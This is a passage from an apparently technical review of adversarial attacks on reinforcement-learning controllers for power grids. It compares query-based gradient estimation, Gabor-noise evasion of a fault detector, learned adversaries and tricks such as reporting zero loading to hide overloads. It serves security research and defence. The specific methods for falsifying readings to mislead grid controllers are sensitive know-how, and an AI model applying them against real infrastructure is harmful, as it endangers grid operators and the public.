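Here eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so only reading i changes. The attacker repeats this for every reading to get the whole gradient.

In the earlier two-line example, the agent switches when m = 3A − 2B − 1.11 is positive, and m is 0.15 at the true loadings of 1.02 and 0.90. The attacker doesn't know this formula but can calculate m by subtracting the agent's score for waiting from its score for switching. With δ = 0.01, raising A gives m = 0.18 and lowering it gives 0.12, so the slope is 0.06 / 0.02 = 3. Raising B gives 0.13 and lowering it gives 0.17, so the slope is −2. With these four queries, the attacker has found the same slopes that a white-box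 attacker would read from the weights.

An attacker could save queries by only raising each reading and comparing the result with the original score, but the estimated slope is less accurate when the network is nonlinear. With the extra term 50(B − 0.90)² from the earlier example, raising B gives a score of 0.135, and the estimated slope is −1.5 instead of −2. The two-sided formula still gives −2 because the extra term is the same in both directions and cancels out. The one-sided estimate would often be good enough, since FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each slope.

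The attack depends much more on seeing the scores. In all four queries above, m stays positive and the agent decides to switch, so an attacker who saw only the decision would estimate both slopes as zero. *Decision-based* attacks have to search for the point where the decision changes. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019), a study of image classifiers, describes them as much harder to design than attacks that can use the scores.

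The defence in that study's title adds randomness to the outputs. It exploits another weakness of the formula, which magnifies small errors because it divides by 2δ. An error of 0.06 in one answer would change the estimated slope by 3, enough to hide the effect of line A completely. The attacker could average repeated answers, but that takes more queries.

### What a gradient costs

Two queries per reading, repeated at every step of PGD, come to

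queries = 2 × d × K

for an observation of d numbers and K steps. *Prior Convictions* (2018), which studies attacks on image classifiers, calls the cost of this basic method prohibitive because images contain so many numbers. Grid observations are much smaller. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems* (2020) used finite differences against an agent that manages energy in delivery vehicles, and describes the computing burden as insignificant for its short list of inputs.

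Topology agents fall in between. The agent in *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (2020) controls a 14-bus grid and takes 324 numbers as input. Lehna and colleagues gave their agents 1,221 inputs for the second contest of 2020. The table uses 20 PGD steps, as in Chung and Zhang's white-box attack, and assumes that the attacker must finish before the agent next acts.

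| Agent | Numbers read | Queries per gradient | Queries for 20 steps | Time between actions | Queries per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage, 6-bus grid | 18 | 36 | 720 | 15 minutes | 0.8 |
| Home battery | 31 | 62 | 1,240 | 1 hour | 0.3 |
| Topology, 14-bus grid | 324 | 648 | 12,960 | 5 minutes | 43 |
| Topology, second 2020 contest | 1,221 | 2,442 | 48,840 | 5 minutes | 163 |
| Load shedding | 7 | 14 | 280 | 0.1 seconds | 2,800 |

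The load-shedding agent has the fewest readings in the table, but an attacker would have to query it by far the fastest, even without counting the older readings it also uses. Whether a query attack is practical therefore depends on how often the agent acts as well as how many readings it uses.

Computing power is unlikely to limit attacks on the slower agents. The 14-bus topology network needs about 220,000 multiplications per query, so an ordinary laptop can run thousands of queries a second. A server that accepts only one observation every five minutes would stop the attack, however fast the network runs. Running time matters even in simulation, where it led Tjhay and colleagues to use single-step FGSM in one of their attackers.

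The attacker can also skip 96 of the 324 inputs, which record the busbar each piece of equipment is connected to, whether each line is in service and how long it has been overloaded. The attacker may learn something about the network by changing a line's status from 1 to 0.99, but no real switch would report that value. Skipping these inputs reduces the number of queries needed to estimate a gradient from 648 to 456.

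An attacker can also save queries by changing all the readings at once, in a random direction, and measuring how the score changes. *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) describes this approach, which takes two queries per direction regardless of the number of readings. With fifty directions, each gradient estimate for the 14-bus agent would take 100 queries, but it would be rougher because each comparison mixes the effects of all the readings.

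*Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead samples some of the inputs, using the fact that pixels with large gradients tend to be close together in images. In a grid observation, two neighbouring numbers may describe lines at opposite ends of the network, so an attacker would probably have to know the grid's layout to use the same shortcut.

In *Black-box adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning-based proportional-integral-derivative controllers*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a gradient-free method related to Chen and colleagues' to attack a faster controller, an agent that helps keep a grid's frequency stable. They chose the method because a realistic attacker has limited capabilities, and then used adversarial training to make the controller more robust. Their abstract gives no figures for the damage.

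### Voltage agents under attack

Chen and colleagues ran their voltage agents in the simulator described in *Gym-ANM* (2021). Its standard 6-bus task models a local network with three loads, a solar plant, a wind farm, a battery and a fossil-fuel generator that balances supply and demand. Every 15 minutes, the agent limits solar and wind output, charges or discharges the battery, and adjusts reactive power, which affects voltage. It has to plan ahead, for example by charging the battery on a windy night to supply electric cars in the morning.

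The reward is the negative of the sum of the energy lost and a penalty for voltages and line flows outside their limits, so scores closer to zero are better. Chen and colleagues also built a 39-bus version of the problem. The table shows average scores on this version over 200 samples, with a budget of 5 per cent. A2C, or advantage actor-critic, is another policy-based training method. The third controller, explained below, has no neural network.

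| Controller, 39-bus grid | No attack | Attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −2.91 | −15.44 | 12.53 |
| A2C | −1.42 | −8.21 | 6.79 |
| Model predictive control | −1.41 | −2.44 | 1.03 |

By default, the simulator deducts 2.5 points per step for a bus whose voltage is 0.01 outside its permitted range, and 20,000 points for a grid collapse. If the 39-bus task used the same settings and the scores are averages per step, PPO's loss is equivalent to one bus staying 0.05 outside its range, or several buses straying by less. A single collapse in 200 samples would have lowered the average by 100. Under these assumptions, the attack caused persistent violations but no blackouts.

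PPO's score improved by 1.19 points under random noise, which makes its results harder to trust. The noise might have helped, perhaps by disrupting a mistake that the agent kept repeating. PPO may have been poorly trained, since its initial loss was about twice as large as A2C's. But the gain is at least as likely to be due to chance, because the standard deviations in these experiments are large.

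If the 200 samples in each test are independent, the standard error of the difference between two averages is about a tenth of the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 6, a gap of 1.19 would be only about two standard errors and could plausibly be chance. The standard deviation would have to exceed 60 for PPO's loss of 12.53 to be as easily explained by chance. The attack therefore almost certainly harmed PPO, but the apparent benefit of noise may be chance. Samples from the same simulated day would be less independent, which would make both results less certain.

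The table is not enough to conclude that PPO is more fragile than A2C, because agents trained with the same algorithm can turn out differently. *Gym-ANM* trained each of its algorithms with five random seeds for this reason.

### A controller that plans with a model

*Model predictive control* (MPC) plans the next several steps using a mathematical model of the grid, rather than learning by trial and error. It carries out only the first step, then makes a new plan from the next readings.

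The most useful comparison is between MPC and A2C, because they scored almost the same before the attack. A2C then lost 6.6 times as much as MPC. Worse initial performance can't explain this difference, so A2C's fragility probably comes partly from its learned policy.

This has a plausible explanation. When a false reading overstates demand by 5 per cent, MPC calculates a plan for a grid with 5 per cent more demand, and that plan is usually tolerable for the real grid too. A neural network has no such guarantee because it has learned good responses only to the kinds of readings in its training data. An attacker can push many readings into an unusual combination and get a response that would suit neither the real grid nor the one in the false readings.

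But the MPC controllers in *Gym-ANM* also depend on different inputs. They use the DC approximation, a simplified model that assumes every voltage is close to normal and lines lose no energy, so false voltage readings would have little or no effect on their plans. They also leave reactive power at zero, while an attacker can trick a trained agent into setting it badly.

An MPC controller's vulnerability to false readings also depends on its forecasts. *Gym-ANM* offers one MPC controller that assumes current demand and generation will continue, and another that receives perfect forecasts. False demand readings could mislead the first controller's whole plan. Against the second, an attacker could corrupt little except the battery's reported charge, unless they could also falsify the forecasts. MPC's resistance might then come partly from protected forecasts, which an operator could also give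 to a neural network.

A fair comparison of PPO, A2C and MPC would give all three controllers the same inputs and let the attacker make the same number of queries to each. Finite differences work on any controller that turns readings into numbers, so an attacker can use them against MPC without knowing how it plans. False readings chosen to fool PPO or A2C would be a much weaker test of MPC than readings chosen specifically to fool it.

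### A topology agent that was already failing

On L2RPN, Chen and colleagues' attack lowered the topology agent's reward from 202 to 42, a drop of 79 per cent. But even without an attack, the agent survived only about 18 steps, or an hour and a half at five minutes per step. By contrast, *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), which uses the contests' 14-bus grid, allows test runs of up to 6,048 steps, or three weeks.

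If the reward of 202 is a total for those 18 steps, the agent earned about 11 points per step. At that rate, a total of 42 would represent fewer than four steps. The grid would have blacked out that morning without the attack, which may have brought the blackout forward by about 70 minutes.

Poor training could also explain why the attack was easy. The agent's top Q-values were so close together that false readings could reorder them. Q-values can be close because several actions are equally good, but in an agent that fails this quickly, they may be close because the network hasn't learned which actions are better. A more competent agent's top Q-values might be further apart, so that an attacker would have to change its readings more to cause a serious mistake.

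A do-nothing agent would have been a helpful baseline here too. If it lasted longer than 18 steps, an attack that made the trained agent stop acting would have improved the agent's score. Without that baseline, the experiment shows that an attacker can find harmful readings through queries alone, but not how much a competent topology agent would lose. Tjhay and colleagues' retest on a stronger agent addresses that question.

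### Querying an agent and watching one

Query access is a strong assumption in these experiments, even though it excludes the weights. The attacker can submit any observation, including one that describes a state the grid has never been in. The agent returns numbers, not just a command, and answers hundreds or thousands of these queries while the real grid's state stays fixed. Only the final false observation affects the grid.

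Someone who can only watch a live controller cannot choose its inputs. If the controller makes one decision every five minutes, the observer sees 288 pairs of observations and actions a day, and would need 45 days to collect as many pairs as the 14-bus attack uses in 20 steps. Those pairs would still be unsuitable for finite differences, which need observations that are identical except for one reading. On a live grid, demand, generation and line flows all change together.

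An intruder who can alter live readings could try to run the test on the real controller, but each trial would feed into an actual control decision. The agent might switch a line in response, changing the grid before the next trial, and a query attack on one moment would turn into weeks of visible interference. A log from passive observation is better suited to training a surrogate, as Broda-Milian and colleagues did with their battery agents, because a surrogate can learn from whatever states occur.

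How much an attacker can learn from a command also depends on the type of agent. A topology agent's switching command doesn't include the scores behind it, but the 6-bus voltage agent sends six numerical settings, which can change slightly when its readings do. An attacker could therefore estimate slopes from the voltage agent's commands without seeing any internal scores.

Even numerical commands can mislead an attacker. If an agent selects an action the equipment can't perform, *Gym-ANM* carries out the nearest possible action instead. An attacker who saw only the action carried out might change a reading, see no difference, and wrongly conclude that the reading doesn't affect the agent's choice. PPO and A2C agents can also choose at random from a range of likely actions, so identical queries may return different commands. The attacker would then have to average several answers to estimate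 the slope of the command with respect to each reading.

### Procedural noise

An attacker can avoid estimating a slope for each reading by adding a ready-made pattern to all of them. Sabounchi and Wei-Kocsis (2021), in *A Practical Adversarial Attack on Contingency Detection of Smart Energy Systems*, argue that gradient methods are too slow for controls that must respond quickly. They instead use *procedural noise*, a pattern that a formula generates from a few settings.

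The target was a detector, not a controller. This neural network reads voltages on a 9-bus test grid and estimates the probability that a fault or attack is under way. In the simulation, a physical attack hits a generator after 5.4 seconds, and the false readings are meant to keep the network from detecting it. Fooling the detector wouldn't harm the grid directly, but it could delay the response to a fault or attack that did.

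The pattern is Gabor noise, which *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) had used to fool image classifiers. It adds together many copies of a wave that fades away from its centre:

g(x, y) = K · exp(−πσ²(x² + y²)) · cos(2πF₀(x cos ω₀ + y sin ω₀))

K sets the wave's height, σ sets how quickly it fades, F₀ sets how closely spaced its ripples are, and ω₀ sets their direction. In an image, x and y give the position of a pixel. Sabounchi and Wei-Kocsis instead use a measurement's value as x and ln(bus number + 1) as y, so y is 0.69 for bus 1 and 2.30 for bus 9.

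A second neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, sets σ, F₀ and ω₀. Its reward rises when the detector's output moves away from the correct answer, and falls when the noise is large or the voltages stray from normal. After training, the network can adjust the noise almost immediately as new readings arrive.

This attacker needs less knowledge than one who estimates a gradient for every reading, but still needs to see the detector's outputs during training, which Sabounchi and Wei-Kocsis assume the attacker gets by eavesdropping. The attack is black-box by this report's definitions. Its main advantage is speed during the attack. Estimating a gradient for nine voltages would take only 18 queries, but even those could take too long when a fault develops within seconds.

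The noise changed voltages by at most 1% of their normal value, a tenth of the limit in Chung and Zhang's attacks. Without the noise, the detector recognized the fault promptly. Sabounchi and Wei-Kocsis report that the attack significantly reduced accuracy, but they plot the detector's estimated probability and give no accuracy values.

It is also unclear why Gabor noise should work on a power grid. Image networks respond to local textures, which Gabor noise can imitate, but the detector is a fully connected network that isn't designed to detect them. Bus numbers are also only labels, so renumbering the buses would change the noise without changing the grid.

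Ordinary measurement errors could be about as large as a change of 0.01. The detector may be oversensitive, in which case random noise might fool it too. Sabounchi and Wei-Kocsis don't compare their attack with random noise. Another useful test would be to choose the three Gabor settings at random, which requires no access to the detector. If random settings did as much damage as the trained ones, the attacker would have gained nothing from seeing the detector's outputs.

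## A stronger topology agent that resisted query-based attacks

Tjhay and colleagues attacked a much better topology agent with a query attack similar to the one Chen and colleagues used. That attack did little harm, but an attacker they trained by reinforcement learning did a great deal of harm.

Their study belongs to AI4REALNET, a European project that develops AI assistants for the operators of power grids, railways and air traffic. The project runs from October 2023 to March 2027 and includes the transmission operators RTE and TenneT, according to slides by its coordinator, Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*. The European Union's AI Act requires AI systems in high-risk sectors to be robust but gives no detailed method for measuring robustness, and Tjhay and colleagues propose one. The project's page on the European Commission's CORDIS site, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, also lists a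 report on test protocols that cover robustness.

In the project's design, the assistant suggests actions and a human operator decides whether to adopt them. But the agent acted on its own in the attack tests, so no operator could reject a strange action before it reached the simulated grid.

### How the curriculum agent decides

The agent under attack was the "curriculum agent", open-source software that Lehna and colleagues developed from a Huawei team's entry in the second L2RPN contest of 2020. That entry placed second in the track with an opponent. The agent's training has four stages, named after people in a school.

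Whenever a line's loading passes 92.5 per cent of its limit, the Teacher simulates all 66,918 possible topology actions and records the best. The designers kept 208 of the actions that came up most often, and Lehna and colleagues later added 300 that keep the grid stable if a line fails. The Tutor is a rule-based controller that simulates the actions on this shorter list and looks for the one that leaves the busiest line with the lowest loading. The Junior is a neural network that learns to imitate the Tutor. The Senior starts with the Junior's weights and improves through PPO.

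The finished agent uses the network only when a line passes 90 per cent of its limit. Otherwise, it only reconnects lines that are out of service. The network gives each action a probability, and the agent considers the actions from most to least probable until it finds a suitable one. Lehna and colleagues attribute a large part of the agent's score to reconnecting lines and simulating actions before carrying them out.

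These figures come from a grid with 36 substations. Tjhay and colleagues used the 14-bus grid, where the action list and perhaps the threshold would differ. They ran 35 episodes, each lasting up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks of simulated time.

### Three attackers

All three attackers falsify the agent's readings without changing the grid itself. The first, the random baseline, imitates faulty equipment and uses no information about the agent.

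The second attack queries the agent to estimate a gradient by finite differences, as Chen and colleagues did. It then shifts the readings in the direction most likely to change the agent's action, moving each by at most 10 per cent of its true value.

The third is a learned adversary. It alters the readings, observes what the agent does and what happens to the grid, and learns which alterations lead to the worst results. It can replace a reading with zero or a very large number.

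| Attacker | What it needs from the agent | Largest change to a reading | Actions changed per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults, at full frequency | Nothing | Can drop to zero | 33.7 |
| Estimated gradient | Scores in reply to queries | 10 per cent | 1.7 |
| Learned adversary | A long training run against it in a simulator | Zero or a very large value | 53.4 |

Tjhay and colleagues compared the agent's reward, survival time and reward per action under attack with their normal values. Under the estimated-gradient attack, reward and survival time stayed above 90 per cent of normal in most cases. The learned adversary reduced all three measures to below 30 per cent of normal.

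At 1.7 changes per 1,000 steps, the gradient attack would alter 13 or 14 actions in a full four-week run. It even raised the agent's reward per action to more than 120 per cent of normal. If total reward was no higher than usual, the agent must have taken at least a sixth fewer actions. Some of the false readings may therefore have prevented unnecessary switching.

### Why the ranking doesn't measure knowledge

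Random faults changed 20 times as many actions as the estimated gradient did, even though they use no knowledge of the agent, so the table doesn't show that an attacker needs to know an agent well to hurt it. The obvious difference is the size of the changes, since a reading that falls to zero has changed by 100 per cent, ten times the gradient attacker's limit.

The learned adversary has the same advantage and could use it to delay the agent's activation. Suppose the activation rule uses the false readings and has a threshold of 90 per cent. An attacker who can change readings by at most 10 per cent can make a line at 98 per cent of its limit appear to be at 88 per cent, which keeps the agent idle. If the line's loading rises to 101 per cent, the lowest figure the attacker can report is 90.9 per cent, and the agent activates. The simulator normally disconnects a line only after three consecutive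 overloaded steps, so the agent still has a few minutes to respond.

An attacker who can report zero loading does not have this problem and can hide the overload until the simulator disconnects the line. The attacker can also report a huge loading when the grid is quiet, which would make the agent start switching when it should do nothing.

Needless switching can be very damaging. In experiments without an attacker, van der Sar and colleagues trained a PPO agent to act above 95 per cent loading on a 14-bus grid, then tested it with different thresholds:

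| Agent acts when a line's loading passes | Share of steps survived |
|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 87 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 96 per cent |

Every row used the same network. Activating it more often was enough to turn a good controller into a bad one, and a single absurd reading could have much the same effect. Tjhay and colleagues' adversary could have learned to exploit this, but whether it did is a guess.

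The two attackers also have different goals. The gradient attacker tries to change the agent's current action, but the new action may be just as good. The learned adversary's reward depends on what happens to the grid over time, so its training favors ruinous changes over harmless ones. Wan and colleagues' load-shedding attacks showed how much the goal can matter even when the attacker's knowledge stays the same.

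The learned adversary does not have the agent's weights either. It is a black-box attacker that trains for a long time in a simulator, whereas the gradient attacker makes a limited number of queries about one moment. Researchers could test what the long training contributes by holding the learned adversary to the same 10 per cent limit. If it still cut survival below 30 per cent, planning ahead would be the main cause of the damage. If the agent recovered most of its performance, the cause would be the adversary's freedom to send absurd values, which a simple range check might catch.

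Part of the gap between 1.7 and 53.4 changed actions could be a result of the damage instead of its cause. An agent in trouble spends more time above the activation threshold, so an attacker has more decisions to change.

### Why the same method looked devastating in 2021

Chen and colleagues estimated gradients in essentially the same way and cut their topology agent's reward by 79 per cent. The difference in results must come from the agents, the tasks or the attacks.

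#### The attack's objective

This explanation is the easiest to reject. For topology agents, Chen and colleagues maximize the cross-entropy between the agent's original choice and its choice on the false readings, which pushes the agent away from its original choice. Tjhay and colleagues use a very similar objective.

The attacks also differed in that Chen and colleagues took repeated PGD steps, while Tjhay and colleagues took a single FGSM step. Using a single step probably made the later attack weaker, but earlier results suggest it wouldn't explain so large a gap. Repeating the steps did not strengthen Wan and colleagues' untargeted attack, and Chung and Zhang's voltage agent lost more reward under FGSM than under PGD.

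The budgets are harder to compare, and neither attacker is clearly more restricted. Chen and colleagues give a limit of 0.05 on rescaled readings for their voltage task. If they used the same limit for topology, and a loading of 1 stayed at 1 after rescaling, the attacker could report a nearly idle line at 0.02 as 0.07. With a limit of 10 per cent of the true value, it could report only 0.022. For a line at full load, however, the 10 per cent limit allows twice as large a change as the 0.05 limit.

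#### The task

The difference in task can explain part of the contrast with Chen and colleagues' voltage results. Even a small error in the readings can shift a voltage agent's numerical settings, but a topology agent picks from a list and may still make the same choice.

But Chen and colleagues also attacked a topology agent, and its performance dropped badly. Both studies used L2RPN simulations, although the grids may have differed in size. The task can't be the main reason why attacks did so much damage to that agent and barely affected the other.

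#### The strength of the agent

The curriculum agent is stronger than Chen and colleagues' agent, which lasted only an hour and a half even when it wasn't attacked. Lehna and colleagues ran the curriculum agent through 24 week-long scenarios on the larger contest grid, with 30 random seeds. It survived four of the scenarios with every seed, despite an opponent that disconnected lines.

It is less clear why a stronger agent should be better protected from false readings. Perhaps a better-trained network's top scores are further apart than the closely spaced Q-values of Chen and colleagues' agent.

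Lehna and colleagues' results for the Junior suggest otherwise. Its first choice matched the Tutor's only about 37 per cent of the time, but the Tutor's action was among its top 20 in 92 per cent of cases. The network seems to rank useful actions highly but often fails to put the best one first. If this remains true of the Senior after PPO training, false readings might reorder its top choices quite easily, but the agent would still do well if most of the top 20 were acceptable.

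Simulating actions before carrying them out would also help, because the agent can reject a bad action that the attack has moved to the top of the list. How well this works depends on whether the simulation starts from the true readings or the false ones. Even with false readings, an error of up to 10 per cent may be too small to make a disastrous action look safe. Nobody has tested the curriculum agent under attack with this check switched off, so the check's contribution is still conjecture.

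#### The activation rule

The agent probably resisted these attacks largely because a rule keeps it idle below 90 per cent loading. Lehna and colleagues confirm that the rule exists, while Chen and colleagues describe nothing like it for their agent. When the rule is in force, the agent does nothing, even if an attacker changes how its neural network ranks every action.

This could make the agent look far harder to fool than its network is. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent has to choose an action in only 20 of every 1,000 steps. Changing 1.7 of those choices would mean fooling the network more than 8 per cent of the time. If the network had to choose at every step and was just as easy to fool, the attack would change more than 80 actions per 1,000 steps, well above the learned adversary's 53. The rate per 1,000 steps is therefore a poor measure of how easily the network is fooled,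 and the rate per *decision* would be a better one.

An attacker with a 10 per cent budget could target the activation rule itself by making any line loaded above about 82 per cent appear to pass the 90 per cent threshold, which would activate the agent unnecessarily. The gradient attack isn't designed to do this, because it follows the gradient of the network's output, and the rule sits outside the network and provides no gradient. The rise in reward per action also suggests that the attack didn't cause a large amount of extra switching.

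Van der Sar and colleagues' threshold experiments support this explanation indirectly. They show that an agent's survival can depend enormously on when the rule lets it act, but the experiments included no falsified readings. Running the estimated-gradient attack on the curriculum agent with the rule on and off would test the explanation directly. Repeating that test with the check on actions switched off would separate the effects of the two protections. It would also be useful to add an activation rule to Chen and colleagues' agent, which might then survive much longer even without an attack.

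The threshold also involves a trade-off that doesn't show up in tests without an attacker. Van der Sar and colleagues got the best survival with a threshold of 99 per cent, and topology agents in the work they reviewed use about 93 per cent on average. But an attacker who can lower readings by 10 per cent could keep an agent with a 99 per cent threshold idle until a line reached 110 per cent of its limit, well into the range where the simulator starts counting down to disconnection. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the agent would start acting as soon as the line passed its limit, even under the same attack. A designer who expects false readings may therefore want a lower threshold than the one that scores best in ordinary tests.

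## How success and transfer compare across the experiments

The curriculum agent lost less than a tenth of its reward to an attacker who could query it, while Chen and colleagues' topology agent lost almost four-fifths to an attacker with the same knowledge. Something other than the attacker's knowledge must therefore explain the difference. The table shows the main results of the six sets of experiments. "Random" means random noise where the attacker falsifies readings, and randomly chosen lines where the attacker causes outages.

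| Study | Grid and agent | Channel | Knowledge used | Budget | Lost to random | Lost to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and Zhang | 123-bus, voltage | Readings | Weights | 0.1 | Not tested | 16.2 |
| Wan and colleagues | 39-bus, load shedding (SAC) | Readings | Weights | 0.060 on average | Not tested | 24,857 |
| Wan and colleagues | 39-bus, load shedding (DQN) | Readings | Surrogate | Attacks built on SAC | Not tested | Score 8.46 times worse |
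| Pan and colleagues | 14-bus, topology (KAIST) | Outages | Training run against the agent | One line per 50 steps | 54.8 | 89.2 |
| Pan and colleagues | 36 substations, topology (KAIST) | Outages | Training run against the agent | One line per 50 steps | 108.8 | 122.0 |
| Pan and colleagues | 36 substations, topology (KAIST) | Outages | Surrogate (NANYANG) | One line per 50 steps | 108.8 | 97.1 |
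| Broda-Milian and colleagues | Home battery (discrete PPO) | Readings | Weights | 0.05 | Not significant | 0.08 |
| Broda-Milian and colleagues | Home battery (discrete PPO) | Readings | Surrogate from logs | 0.05 | Not significant | 0.03 |
| Chen and colleagues | 6-bus, voltage (PPO) | Readings | Queries | 0.05 | 2.98 | 5.78 |
| Chen and colleagues | 39-bus, voltage (PPO) | Readings | Queries | 0.05 | Gained 1.19 | 12.53 |
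| Chen and colleagues | 39-bus, voltage (A2C) | Readings | Queries | 0.05 | 0.80 | 6.79 |
| Chen and colleagues | L2RPN, topology | Readings | Queries | Unclear | 33.6 | 160.2 |
| Tjhay and colleagues | 14-bus, topology | Readings | Queries | 10% of each reading | Under 10% in most tests (sensor faults) | Under 10% |
| Tjhay and colleagues | 14-bus, topology | Readings | Training run against the agent, plus queries | Zero or a very large value | Under 10% in most tests (sensor faults) | Over 70% |

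Each study scores its agents on its own scale, so losses are comparable only within a study. For the battery, the loss is the rise in the building's electricity score. The table leaves out the attacks by Zheng and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues, whose results come second-hand from a review.

### Does more knowledge mean more damage?

Only two of the grid studies allow a reasonable comparison of attacks on the same agent. In the battery study, the attacker with access to the agent's weights did more than twice as much damage as the one with a surrogate model. Part of that gap may come from the attack method, because the white-box attack took 100 PGD steps and the surrogate attack took one.

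In the outage experiments, the KAIST agent lost most to the adversary trained against it, as expected, but the NANYANG agent lost more to the adversary trained against the KAIST agent than to the one trained against it.

An attacker with less knowledge of the agent can do as much harm as one with more if its objective is better. Broda-Milian and colleagues found that their surrogate attack, which tried to reverse the battery's action, raised electricity use about as much as a white-box attack that tried only to change the action. With a budget of 0.07, the surrogate attack also matched a learned adversary that could change the temperature reading by 0.16 and the electricity price by 0.52. In Tjhay and colleagues' tests, the learned adversary was far more harmful than the gradient attack, so the ranking of the methods depends on the study.

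The closest thing to a controlled comparison is *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which did not study power grids. It tested attacks that used the weights, a surrogate or queries against the same agents, under the same budgets. The table gives the agents' rewards. TORCS is a driving simulator, Pong and Enduro are Atari games, and HalfCheetah and Hopper are simulated robots.

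| Task and budget | No attack | Weights | Surrogate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORCS, 0.05 | 571.4 | 5.8 | 45.2 | 11.9 |
| TORCS, 0.10 | 571.4 | 5.9 | 18.6 | 14.9 |
| Pong, 0.005 | 6.0 | −14.0 | −14.0 | −13.0 |
| Enduro, 0.005 | 43.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.005 | 8,257 | 3,448 | 2,150 | 6,174 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.01 | 8,257 | 980 | 1,022 | 1,274 |
| Hopper, 0.005 | 3,061 | 1,703 | 1,737 | 1,731 |

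In most rows, knowing the weights helped the attacker very little. The transfer ratio for TORCS at the smaller budget, for example, is 526.2 / 565.6, or 0.93. The exception is HalfCheetah at 0.005, where the query attack did less than half as much damage as the white-box attack. The surrogate attack did 27 per cent more damage than the white-box attack, so the white-box attack must have been far from the best possible one.

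Doubling the attack budget on HalfCheetah almost eliminated the difference between the three attackers. With a large enough budget, even a rough gradient will ruin the agent, so the experiment can no longer measure how much an attacker gains from better knowledge.

The TORCS tests also show roughly how many queries an attacker needs to match the surrogate attack. At the smaller budget, when the attacker estimated slopes for only some of the pixels, about 1,230 queries per image lowered the agent's score to 220.6, about 2,040 lowered it to 89.8 and about 3,510 lowered it to 43.2. Roughly 3,500 queries per image therefore matched the surrogate attack, which lowered the score to 45.2. Estimating every slope took 14,112 queries and lowered the score to 11.9. At the larger budget, 1,230 queries were enough to lower it to 22.3.

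These comparisons are still flawed because the two attacks had different objectives. The query attacker aimed for the action with the lowest value, whereas the white-box attack followed an earlier method that only pushes the agent away from its preferred action. This poorer objective may have reduced the white-box attacker's advantage.

### Why a ranking across the studies would mislead

The attacker's objective can affect the results more than any other factor in the table. When Wan and colleagues changed only the objective of their I-FGSM attack on the SAC agent, the loss grew about sevenfold.

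Tjhay and colleagues' results show that an agent can keep most of its reward even when some of its actions are replaced with very different ones. They scored how similar each new action was to the one it replaced, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.240 under the gradient attack and 0.025 under the learned adversary, so the gradient attack tended to cause milder substitutions. Random faults caused the least similar substitutions, with scores of 0.004 to 0.005. With a fault probability of 80 per cent per step, they changed 26.6 actions per 1,000 steps, but the agent still kept more than 90 per cent of its reward. To succeed, an attack has to cause the wrong substitution at a bad moment, which neither the number of changed actions nor their similarity measures.

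Budgets with the same number can also differ greatly in size, because Chung and Zhang's is a fraction of normal voltage, while the battery study's is a fraction of each reading's range over a year. An outage budget can't be converted to either unit.

The strength of the agent matters too, since Chen and colleagues' topology agent was failing even without an attack. Their attack was similar to the one that the curriculum agent resisted, and both took repeated PGD steps. Only Tjhay and colleagues' learned adversary used single-step FGSM, so FGSM can't explain why their gradient attack had so little effect.

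On Chen and colleagues' topology task, random noise lowered the agent's score by 33.6 points, but the scores varied so much that this loss could be due to chance. It is only slightly more than one standard error, if the 200 samples were independent. The attack lowered the score by 160.2 points, which is about twelve standard errors. On the 39-bus grid, PPO gained 1.19 under noise. The reported standard deviations are only 1.1 and 1.8, so this gain is about eight standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. The noise probably disrupted a mistake that the agent kept making, which makes this agent a poor one for judging attacks.

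The labels "white-box" and "black-box" also make results harder to compare. Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024), in *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, tested five training algorithms on simulated robots under attacks with both labels. Their black-box attacks never query the agent and add noise by simple rules, such as always pushing a reading in the direction of its sign. They describe this as a first step, which is reasonable, but the gap between their two kinds of attack measures how much using the gradient improves on rule-based noise, rather than how much an attacker loses by having to estimate the gradient from queries.

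### Three reasons why an attack might transfer

Attacks may transfer between agents that learn the same task because those agents may respond to the same readings in the same direction. In the two-line example, the agent switches when 3A − 2B − 1.11 is positive, and an FGSM attack stops it by changing the reported loadings from 1.02 and 0.90 to 0.97 and 0.95. Another agent might switch when 2A − B − 1.05 is positive. That expression is 0.09 at the true readings and −0.06 at the false ones, so the attack also stops the second agent. It works on both because each agent has a positive slope for A and a negative one for B.

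Now suppose an agent switches whenever the two lines are heavily loaded together, so that 2A + B − 2.80 is positive. The true readings give 0.14 and the false ones give 0.09, so the agent still switches and the transferred attack fails. A white-box attacker, who knows the agent's weights, could use the same budget to lower both readings by 0.05, which gives −0.01 and stops the agent from switching.

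The surrogate and the victim may read the same list of measurements and rescale them in the same way. If they rescale differently, the same attack changes their inputs by different amounts. Suppose the surrogate divides a line's flow by its full range of 200 MW, so that a change of 0.05 in its input is 10 MW. If the victim divides by a standard deviation of 20 MW, its input would change by 0.5. With the scales reversed, the attacker would move the reading by 1 MW and the victim's input would change by 0.005, probably too little to matter. Experiments often use the same preprocessing code for both agents, which makes the scales match without any effort by the attacker.

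Some events are dangerous whichever agent is in control, because the grid itself has weak points. For example, an outage that leaves only one overloaded route supplying a city will lower the performance of two agents even if they have nothing in common.

### Which explanation fits the grid results

Either shared decision boundaries or shared inputs could explain the load-shedding results. Wan and colleagues' three agents read the same seven quantities and learned to handle the same faults, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right. Some of the damage also comes from the grid itself, because all three agents face the same stalled motors.

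Broda-Milian and colleagues trained their surrogate to imitate the agent they attacked, using the same 31 inputs. Their result shows that an attacker can copy much of an agent's decision boundary from a log. It is not evidence that two battery agents trained independently would learn similar boundaries.

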